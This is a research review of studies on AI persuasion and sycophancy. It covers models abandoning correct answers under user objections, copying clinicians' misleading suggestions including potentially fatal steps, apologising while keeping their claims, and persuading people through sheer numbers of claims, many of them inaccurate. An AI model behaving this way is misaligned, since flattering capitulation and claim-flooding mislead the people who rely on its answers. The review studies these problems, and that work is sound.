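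- PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the same counterarguments worked equally well whether researchers described the source as an AI or as a human expert. Esther Boissin, who worked on the study, concludes that people responded to the content.
- De Wynter and Yuan found that people who knew or suspected that they were facing an AI became *more* critical of its arguments.

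Boissin's result may be compatible with Tomaino and Jung's, since people might think an expert is as hard to persuade as an AI. De Wynter and Yuan's result is harder to reconcile. One would expect people who are critical of an argument to also answer it, though the two aren't quite the same.

Any implication for an AI that visibly updates is an inference. Ma and colleagues told participants beforehand that Deliberative AI's figures could change during the discussion, and they did. If Tomaino and Jung are right, this should have encouraged participants to argue back and so made them harder to persuade, which fits the participants' low weight of advice. Visible updating might then protect people from a model that is wrong without changing the quality of its arguments.

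But the same protection would also work against a model that is right. Officers who list reasons for 42% become more attached to that figure, whether or not the applicant deserves it. The AI also doesn't have to be open to argument, because in Tomaino and Jung's experiments, telling people that it was open was enough. A designer could get the effect with figures that move a little after every message, whatever the message contains.

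MIT Sloan reports that when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's suggestions, it defended its original answer harder the more they pushed. If a model never changes its answer, users may learn to stop objecting, which would make them easier to persuade by Tomaino and Jung's account. Researchers could test this by keeping the arguments the same, showing or hiding the AI's changes of position, and comparing the results when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

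### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

People may also fail to argue back because the AI produces too much to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The researchers measured each effect against a chat unrelated to politics.

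The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a later round, 43 of the debaters trained with the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI.

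The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of how well it understood them.

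Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views. This is a correlation, and the limit changed the AI's speed as well as its output, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the change. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say whether each extra claim persuades a little, whether having more claims raises the chance that one will suit the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last explanation would be the worst for defenders of deliberation, because a long list for a wrong answer would impress people just as much.

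The number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation, 75%, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People barely noticed the difference, as the correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

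Policy proposals don't have right answers, so these experiments can't show how often people ended up wrong. But if the admissions model is wrong about an applicant, it can still produce three dozen claims about percentiles, past applicants and typical grades, and many of them will be true. The officer can check or answer only a few before deciding. If people are persuaded by the number of claims, the model's wrong predictions will be nearly as convincing as its correct ones.

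This may also explain why debate protected correct answers in the earlier studies. Two copies of the same model produce about the same amount of text, so neither gains an advantage by writing more. A model arguing with a person does have that advantage. Limiting the model to one or two claims per message would reduce it, but would also make the model less convincing when it is right.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, but less so for admissions, where the officer decides within minutes of the argument. In the fourth experiment, the AI also changed what people did immediately afterwards. It increased the amount they donated to a charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

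How far people move also depends on who they are. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues (2026)* found that people whose opinions changed tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted, none of which bears on whether an argument is sound. But they also tended to enjoy thinking hard, which defenders of deliberation could cite as support.

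### An experiment that could settle it

To test which view is right, researchers have to make the same model argue for both right and wrong answers, and count how often people switch in each direction. Defenders predict that people who start out wrong will often switch when the model is right, but that people who start out right will keep their answer when the model is wrong. Critics predict that both groups will switch about equally often. The average change in accuracy can't distinguish these predictions, because it also depends on how many people were right to begin with.

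The consultancy sessions in the COVID-19 study come close to this design:

| Initial judgement | The consultant argued for | Sessions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

The consultant won over 75% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right, and 51% when it was wrong. Both camps are therefore partly right, since the consultant was 24 points more persuasive when it was right but still talked about half of the people who started with the right answer out of it. Accuracy fell overall because more people started with a right answer than a wrong one. Sceptical judges distinguished the two situations better than mainstream ones, with a gap of 33 points compared with 17, although these subgroups are small.

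These rates also show what might happen with a more realistic adviser that argues for its own prediction and is right more than half the time. This assumes that people would respond as they did in these sessions and that the model's errors would be unrelated to theirs.

| AI's accuracy | AI alone | Person after arguing with the AI | Person after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
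| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

The last column stays the same because a debate presents both answers, whichever one the AI would choose. This is also debate's weakness, because the person never learns what a good model predicts. On these figures, arguing with a single model beats debate once the model is more than about 70% accurate, but from that point the model alone does better still. The figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably trust an adviser more if they knew its record.

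A decisive experiment would need several things that this one lacked, including a group that answers twice without hearing any argument. Even among people whose consultant agreed with them, 10% of those who were right and 19% of those who were wrong changed their answer, so some of the other changes may have had little to do with persuasion. The experiment would also need to control the amount of argument, by making the arguments for right and wrong answers equal in length and number of claims in some sessions and deliberately unequal in others.

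The experiment should also include the model's real mistakes. A model may argue less convincingly for a wrong answer it was told to defend than for a wrong answer it reached itself. Carro and colleagues cite their own earlier work showing that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. If so, testing people with assigned wrong answers overestimates how well they would resist an actual adviser's errors.

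A final test is to have people judge similar cases by themselves later. Those who absorbed good reasons should do better than those who merely gave in. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge over a month whether news headlines and images were real and discuss their answers with an AI. The discussions reduced belief in false stories but didn't give people a lasting ability to spot them unaided.

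## Whether models change their answers for good reasons

Suppose an admissions officer wants to reject an applicant because the officer thinks the applicant's college marks generously, when it actually marks harshly. If the model agrees as soon as the officer objects, it endorses the officer's mistake. If the officer is right about the college but the model never changes its prediction, the officer's knowledge is wasted, and arguing with the model is no more useful than reading its prediction.

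A model that changes its answer can go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the example of 100 applicants, the officer and the model disagreed about 45, and the model was right about 25 of those. If the model always gave way, its final answers would match the officer's and be 70% accurate. If it never gave way, its accuracy would stay at 75%. If it gave way 40% of the time when it was right and 60% when it was wrong, it would give up 10 right answers, correct 12 wrong ones and reach 77%.

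The same rates would ruin a better model. The AI in the ear study was right in about 89% of disagreements, so in every 100 it would abandon about 36 right answers to correct about 7 wrong ones. A *break-even point* captures this. It is the share of disagreements in which the model can be right before its changes do more harm than good, assuming that one side is always right:

break-even point = share of wrong answers corrected ÷ (share of wrong answers corrected + share of right answers abandoned)

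The break-even point here is 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%. It would be 50% for a model that gives way equally often whether it is right or wrong, and 100% for one that only corrects errors.

### The same argument in two settings

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects. They found questions on which two models disagreed and used one model's answer to challenge the other, so the challenges were genuine attempts at the question, not arguments written to mislead. The challenged model's original answer was right about half the time.

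In the conversational versions, the challenge came as a user's reply. In the side-by-side version, the model saw the question and both answers in one message and had to choose the more accurate one. The table shows averages for the eight models and the break-even points calculated from those averages.

| How the other answer reached the model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even point |
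|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| User's reply, full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 60% |
| User's reply, half the reasoning cut | 34% | 52% | 60% |
| User's reply, answer only, in neutral wording | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 55% |

Models abandoned 45% of their right answers when a counterargument came in conversation, but only 31% when it was shown side by side with their own answer. Seven of the eight models followed this pattern, and GPT-4o mini did the opposite. When the challenge was neutrally worded, models gave up 16% of their right answers after seeing only a wrong rival answer and 45% after seeing the full reasoning for it.

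The most effective challenge was a flat assertion with no reasoning. "The answer should be C" may read like a correction from someone with the answer key, which would make accepting it more reasonable than it looks. Argument quality still mattered somewhat. When a separate model graded 319 pairs of arguments out of 25, successful challenges scored an average of 0.9 points higher than the original answers, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower.

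Kim and Khashabi recommend side-by-side judging because it produced the largest gap between errors corrected and right answers abandoned. That gap is the right measure when the model is right in half of all disagreements, as it was here. For a model that is right in 89% of them, every condition in the table would lower accuracy, and the bare answer in neutral wording would lower it least. The wording of a challenge had a far larger effect on how often models gave way than on how well they chose when to do so.

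The models rarely apologised when they changed their answers. They dropped their earlier reasoning or altered it to fit the new answer, so a user who was wrong would read a fluent argument for their wrong answer.

### Arguments, bare objections and apologies

When a user argues against a model's answer, the model receives both an argument and the information that someone disagrees. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the argument. They had seven models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, a model answered the question. If it was right, they then showed it one of these arguments, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice.

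Even the steadiest model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its right answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%. Longer arguments made little difference on average. Fuller reasoning did make a difference in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, but here even the shortest challenge contained a reason. The model being challenged accounted for 77% of the variation in these rates, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12%. Still, choosing the most effective argument for each question from all the models' attempts raised the rate by up to 24 points over a model's own arguments, so a person consulting several AI systems could find an argument that makes a model abandon a right answer.

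These figures cover only right-to-wrong changes, so a low rate could mean either good judgement or stubbornness. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to persuade.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the reverse, an objection with no argument. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the next message called the answer wrong but offered no alternative, the model abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. At these rates, this kind of objection helps only if the model is wrong in more than about 80% of the cases where someone objects.

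When the message simply stated the correct answer, the model corrected 57 of its 81 errors, but when the message stated a plausible wrong answer, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers. Asking it to answer again corrected none of the errors. If an officer tells such a model "that can't be right", the predictions it changes will mostly be good ones, and if the officer names an answer, the model will probably repeat it.

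*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of objections on 14 models and collected 32,340 responses. Five of the six kinds of challenge disputed a fact, the evidence, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, or its right to give advice. The sixth objected that its advice could do harm. All the challenges were stock phrases, such as "That's completely false", that gave the model no new evidence.

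| After the challenge, the model | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Kept its claim | 65% |
| Softened it | 18% |
| Dropped it | 15% |
| Replaced it with another | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of responses, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were right, so dropping one was nearly always a mistake. The study didn't judge whether changes to explanations and advice were justified, and many requests for explanations or advice have no single right answer.

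An apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its answer. Models apologised in a third of their responses, but they kept their original claim in 59% of those cases. Stronger wording raised the apology rate from 23% to 42%. An officer who reads "you're right, I apologise" may therefore think they have corrected the model when it has repeated its answer. Tagging each message is supposed to prevent this confusion.

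These were single challenges, but a report on climate questions that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026 also tested repeated ones. It covered up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). The models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). Fifteen of them also faced users who disputed a correct answer. A blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), cites University College London as saying that all 15 eventually accepted false claims under repeated pressure. They may not have given up every answer, though, and a model is more useful if it withstands more objections before giving way.

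Newer models still differ widely in how often they adopt a user's answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), a user contradicted models' answers to factual questions, half of which the models had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time.

### When the clinician's reasoning comes first

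People don't always wait for a model's answer before giving their own. A doctor may type in a case along with the diagnoses they are considering, and this can influence the model before there is any disagreement to see. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect using 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, some with several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in all. Each version listed possible diagnoses and next steps 20 times per case under each of three conditions:

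- *Model alone.* The model saw only the case.
- *Expert input.* It also saw a clinician's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps.
- *Misleading input.* It saw the same list without the right diagnosis, plus next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

The model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but it still mimicked the clinician. The share of responses with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's list rose from 66% to 94%, and the share with at least three next steps in common rose from 20% to 54%. In a re-run of physicians' answers from the earlier diagnostic trial through GPT-4o, the share with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8% to 79%.

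Expert input made all 21 versions more likely to list the right diagnosis, by an average of 20 percentage points. Some of this improvement must come from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. But all 21 also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which they could not have done just by copying the list.

Misleading input made models less likely to list the right diagnosis by an average of 5 points, and the drop was significant for 14 of the 21 models. GPT-4o lost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The average drop occurred even though the clinician in this condition only failed to mention the right diagnosis and never argued against it.

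The results for next steps are more worrying. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading suggestions by how much harm they could do. Of those that could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 responses, GPT-5 with high reasoning 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11%. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 27 such suggestions, and a model might have proposed some of them anyway.

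Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy because the doctor can't see it happening, whereas a reply of "you're right" at least shows that the model is agreeing.

They then tested the models in open disagreement. Each model chose a final diagnosis from its list, and a simulated clinician argued for a different one. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and otherwise for an alternative that had been hard to rule out in the published discussion.

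| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses abandoned | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| Qwen3 without extended reasoning | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 80% |
| Qwen3 with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% | 64% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anything, so the clinician could learn nothing from its agreement. Lopez and colleagues call the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and Qwen3 "dogmatic", which seems fair for Qwen3 but is a little harsh on GPT-5. GPT-5 was about four times as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as a right one, the best ratio in the table. Still, it kept nearly three-quarters of its wrong diagnoses after being given a good argument for the correct answer.

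Reasons didn't always make the clinician more persuasive. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned 46% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician gave reasons and 17% when they only named an alternative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but take a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though they didn't test this. But almost all the models were less likely to accept implausible diagnoses than plausible ones.

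The study used scripted clinicians whose arguments were short and well written. It also can't show how many real doctors would act on a bad suggestion that came back to them.

### Deference or ordinary updating

The usual explanation for this is that people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so models trained on those ratings learn to agree. Shapira and colleagues argue that this explanation overstates the user's role. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of text, such as documents, search results and corrections, and Shapira and colleagues see a user's mistaken claim as one more piece of text that models weigh too heavily.

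One study tested four models released in 2026 by adding a false claim to a factual question and varying who made the claim. The claim swayed models far more when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. Models also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's.

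Shapira and colleagues also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made almost no difference to whether the models agreed with the user, though a model that agrees to please the user should stop when the user won't see its answer.

This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, but not against habitual flattery, because a model that learned in training to give users' claims too much weight might do so whether or not anyone is watching. Unsupported claims did move models more when they came from the user than from a neutral third party. The gap between conversation and side-by-side judging in Kim and Khashabi's experiment also suggests that models give users' claims extra weight.

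To look for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues turned to two small open models, whose internal weights are public. They wanted to find the weights that help a model give in to users, so for each weight they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the model's *loss* on sycophantic answers, a number that is higher the less likely the model is to produce them:

predicted rise in loss = −(weight) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

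Setting a weight of 0.02 with a slope of −5 to zero, for example, gives a predicted rise of 0.1. From the billions of weights, the researchers excluded those that mattered for ordinary answers and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. The models then gave in to users less and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though the researchers hadn't used any examples of such corrections to choose the weights.

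When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore rely on some of the same weights, but probably not all of them.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked at when the problem appears in training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on examples of good responses to instructions, and then often on people's preferences between responses. Yang and colleagues tested three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage. In one test, they asked the models maths and medical questions and challenged their right answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals.

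| Right-to-wrong changes | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After text prediction only | 66% | 78% | 59% |
| After instruction examples | 53% | 61% | 51% |
| After preference training | 48% | 64% | 45% |
| Final model | 43% | 68% | 46% |

When challenged, all three models changed their answers most often before any training on human approval. One possible reason is that corrections in ordinary writing are usually right, and a text predictor would learn this. Preference training raised the rate for only one of the models.

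Agreement with users' opinions on politics and philosophy developed differently, rising by 8 to 20 points after training on the instruction examples. Giving way on facts and echoing opinions may therefore be separate problems with the same name. Preference training might also have had an indirect effect if some of those examples came from older models that had already been through it. Results from models this small may not apply to the largest ones.

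On either explanation, the models change their answers too readily. An objection without a reason is still evidence that the model may be wrong, just as a model's disagreement is evidence that the officer may be wrong. In the example of 100 applicants, the model's answer is still right in 56% of disagreements, so a sensible model would become much less confident but keep its answer until the officer gave a reason. Tran's model changed 60% of its right answers after an objection without a reason.

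The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If models were only flattering the user, developers could remove the flattery and lose nothing. If models are instead updating in the ordinary way but giving the wrong weight to what they are told, making a model firmer will also make it less likely to change its answer when it should. Shapira and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation. Opus 5, which resisted users best, also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they lowered deference to users and to credible sources together, with a correlation of 0.87.

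### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious fix for the diagnostic trial, getting the model's answer before it sees the person's, could also help here. Lopez and colleagues recommend it for models that agree too readily. In their study, GPT-5 without extended reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of responses when it worked alone and 65.1% after misleading input, so getting its answer first would preserve the higher accuracy.

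Committing to an answer doesn't make a model stick to it. In nearly all the rebuttal experiments, the model had already answered before it was challenged, and GPT-4o still abandoned 97% of its correct diagnoses. Committing first is useful when the first answer is saved where the person can see it. An officer who sees that the model's estimate fell from 62% to 45% after one message can at least consider whether the message justified the change.

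Another option is to start a new session and have the model judge the two answers side by side. For GPT-4.1, this cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 24% to 13%, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 49% to 40%. Its break-even point rose from 68% to 75%, which is an improvement but still too low for a model that is right in 89% of disagreements.

Hiding who made each argument might also help. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers 7 points more often when told that the opposing argument was their own earlier work, and Shapira and colleagues found that models gave extra weight to users' arguments. Neither study varied the names within a side-by-side comparison, so the size of any benefit there is unknown. Hiding the source also removes useful information, because a doctor who has examined the patient deserves more weight than a stranger.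 But models can't verify a user's claim to have such knowledge. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a user's report of a database search result moved most models nearly as much as the result itself.

Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies that need no retraining. One added a statement to the clinician's input that the clinician wasn't confident in their reasoning. This brought GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash back to roughly their unaided accuracy after misleading input, without reducing the benefit of expert input. It was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal ones with no added prompt, and between 37% and 52% depending on the prompt used. Software could add the statement automatically, but the statement would be false whenever the clinician was confident.

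Another approach was to keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 responses. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32% to 5% on average, while keeping about 73% of the helpful ones. The improvement over normal use would be smaller, because the 32% counts any suggestion that appeared at least once in 20 responses, and a doctor would normally see only one response. Running a model 20 times also costs about 20 times as much.

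Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 resist misleading input, but it also reduced the share of wrong diagnoses the model corrected, from 86% to 26%. It made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Deliberative AI, by contrast, can yield too easily, because its formula moves towards the person's position for any argument that scores above zero.

A model could also look for outside evidence before changing its answer. Tran took questions that models still got wrong when asked to answer again, and showed the models one sentence from a relevant document. Models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the right answer, but at most 12% when it didn't, and a sentence without the answer could also make them abandon up to 70% of their right answers. In real use, nobody knows in advance which sentences contain the right answer, and few errors were corrected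 with a filter that lacked this information.

There is some evidence that a model can be both firm and correctable. Tran also tested Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, which got about 140 of 200 trivia questions right. It corrected 50 of its roughly 60 errors when a user objected and named the correct answer, but abandoned only 8 of its right answers when the user objected in the same words and named a wrong one. The scoring was generous because it counted any reply that contained the right name, even if the reply rejected it. Trivia also favours the model, which may recognise a correct name once it sees it but could not check an officer's remark about how a particular college marks in the same way.

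## How being challenged affects people's sense of autonomy

Suppose an admissions officer wants to reject an applicant, argues with a model and ends up making an offer. Whether the officer decided autonomously could mean three things:

- *Feeling.* The officer feels that the decision was their own, which is the sense of autonomy.
- *Final say.* The university's rules let the officer overrule the model.
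- *Independent judgement.* The officer weighed the reasons instead of just adopting the model's answer.

An officer can have any of these without the others. Someone who clicks "accept" on every recommendation has the final say and may feel in charge, although the model is in effect making the decisions. Another officer might check the model's evidence, find it correct and change their mind because of it, yet resent the argument. An officer who sticks to their initial 42% out of annoyance isn't judging independently, because they aren't weighing reasons.

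People don't always notice how much they rely on AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people to see how often they asked a language model to settle personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. The participants were often unaware that they did this, and said they were dissatisfied once they saw the analysis.

People who have the final say can also feel surer of their answers when AI advice has made their judgment worse. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and always let them decline to answer. With the AI available, hardly anyone declined, and people were right about a third as often as those without it but nearly twice as confident. The study measured confidence, which isn't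 the same as a sense of autonomy.

### Pressure or respect

Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's *self-determination theory* suggests that a challenge could make a decision feel less like one's own. The theory holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Acting autonomously here means endorsing what you do, so a person can follow advice autonomously if they agree with it. The theory also predicts that people will hold a choice less firmly if outside pressure led them to it.

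The other theory concerns *reactance*, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) gives the example of advice to eat more healthily, which can strengthen someone's wish to stick with their original choice to reassert their autonomy.

On this view, a model's objection to the officer's 42% estimate is an intrusion. The officer has already made a decision they have the authority to make, and now has to justify it to software. Even a polite objection makes it harder for the officer to let the decision stand without further discussion.

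The opposite view is that a challenge treats the officer as someone who can give and weigh reasons. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. It counts unrequested corrections as support for agency because people who act on false information may fail to get what they want. If the officer thinks a college marks generously when it marks harshly, a model that doesn't correct them lets them reject an applicant they would want to admit.

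Sturgeon and colleagues also test whether models avoid steering people away from their own values. A simulated user has an unusual priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. A model loses points for pushing the user towards the conventional option. Of the developers tested, Anthropic's models supported agency best overall but did worst on this test. Language models wrote the users' messages and graded the replies, so the scores don't measure how a real person would feel.

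The benchmark may offer one way to reconcile the two views. A model that disputes how a college marks may be helping the officer do what they want, while one that disputes how much grades ought to count is questioning the officer's priorities. But this distinction doesn't fully explain how an officer will react, because they could welcome a good argument about values or feel pressured by a fifth message about how a college marks.

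The two views also lead to different predictions. If challenges are pressure, people should feel less ownership of a decision whenever the AI objects, and still less if it keeps objecting. If challenges are a form of respect, the effect should depend on whether the AI gives reasons, responds to the person's own reasons and lets them end the discussion.

### Feeling pushed without moving

In the admissions experiment, 5 of the 48 people who argued with Deliberative AI said that it reduced their agency, and 19 felt that it had listened to them and respected their opinions. These figures come from open comments, and at least half the group mentioned neither, so they don't show what share of people would have agreed with either statement if asked directly.

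As a group, the participants moved little towards the AI's predictions. Their median weight of advice was about a sixth of that for people who saw only the AI's prediction and a chart. An AI that keeps questioning people can therefore feel intrusive even while influencing them much less than one that just displays an answer. But these are group figures, and the five participants who felt their agency reduced might be among those who moved furthest.

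Feeling respected is no better as a guide, because Deliberative AI's formula also moved it towards people whose arguments were weak.

### How people react to disagreement

In a 2026 experiment at the University of Michigan, Atakan Atamer and colleagues gave each of 482 American adults one of three hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Participants made a choice and rated how strongly they believed in it. An AI response then either supported or challenged their reasoning. According to the university's account, published in Gadget as *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), people became more confident when the AI agreed, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed.

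Disagreement did change what participants thought of the AI. They were more likely to see it as machine-like and less able to understand emotions. They were also less interested in using it for similar conversations. Atamer suggests that people may discount a response that challenges them.

That could be reactance, since criticizing the source is one way to resist a message, or it could be a sensible reaction to advice that seemed to miss the point. A rise in confidence after a challenge would have been a clearer sign of reactance, but the university reports no such rise. The dilemmas had no right answers, so staying confident after a single objection wasn't necessarily a mistake. The reported results cover people's confidence and their opinions of the AI, but not whether they felt that the choice was less their own.

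People sometimes change their views when a chatbot argues with them at more length. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people chat in real time with bots that opposed their most polarised political views in various communication styles, and those views became significantly less polarised. A conversation lets people answer back, which might make a challenge easier to accept. But this study measured political attitudes and the Michigan study measured confidence in a personal choice, so the format may not explain the different results.

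Another 2026 experiment, by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior*, compared what people like with what makes them think. Lee (2026) describes the design in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings.

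| Chatbot | What people reported or did |
|---|---|
| Validating | Liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again |
| Challenging | Felt that they learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth |
| Ordinary settings | Similar to the validating chatbot on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought |

Hall and Hart interpret the longer and deeper replies as a sign of greater mental engagement. That supports the view that a challenge brings out people's own reasoning. But people may also write more to defend themselves because they feel attacked. Tomaino and Jung's account of arguing back suggests that defending themselves would strengthen their existing opinion, sound or not. As Lee points out, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered one conversation on one kind of problem.

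An agreeable AI can make people feel supported while leaving them less able to judge for themselves, so liking an AI is a poor substitute for autonomy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that flattering responses made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair conflicts. Three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had broadly similar results.

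People also don't necessarily follow the AI they like. In four experiments described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*, Sidney Scott-Sharoni found that people preferred humanlike agents but complied more with robotic-sounding ones. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a survey in which respondents said they wanted more challenge and correction from chatbots. They might mean it and still enjoy a validating chatbot more.

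### Disagreement from an adviser who shares your values

Park and colleagues tested which kind of AI adviser people would choose. Their 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three advisers.

One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. Someone whose answers put caring for others above achievement would see these replies:

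| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values, opposite decision | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Same values, same decision | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Different values, same decision | Go to the party | It shows competence and builds your reputation | 29% |

People most often wanted to ask the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the other option. Random choice would have given each adviser 33%, so the preference is moderate, though statistically significant against both other advisers. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice partly to consider alternatives.

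The participants here hadn't told the AI what they would do, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Michigan one. The "opposite" decision was the opposite of what the researchers inferred from a questionnaire. Someone who values friendship highly may still have planned to stay home, in which case the adviser was agreeing with them. Those who did lean towards the party got the advice before they had defended an answer. Disagreement may be easier to welcome at that point, although the study didn't test this.

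In the second half of the study, participants considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, and could refuse to use any of the advisers. They refused in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, leaving them the final say, and in 38% when it would act for them. Both conditions used the same six tasks, so the difference comes from the adviser's role. Participants refused in 27% of cases when the adviser would draft messages they could edit, but those cases involved different tasks.

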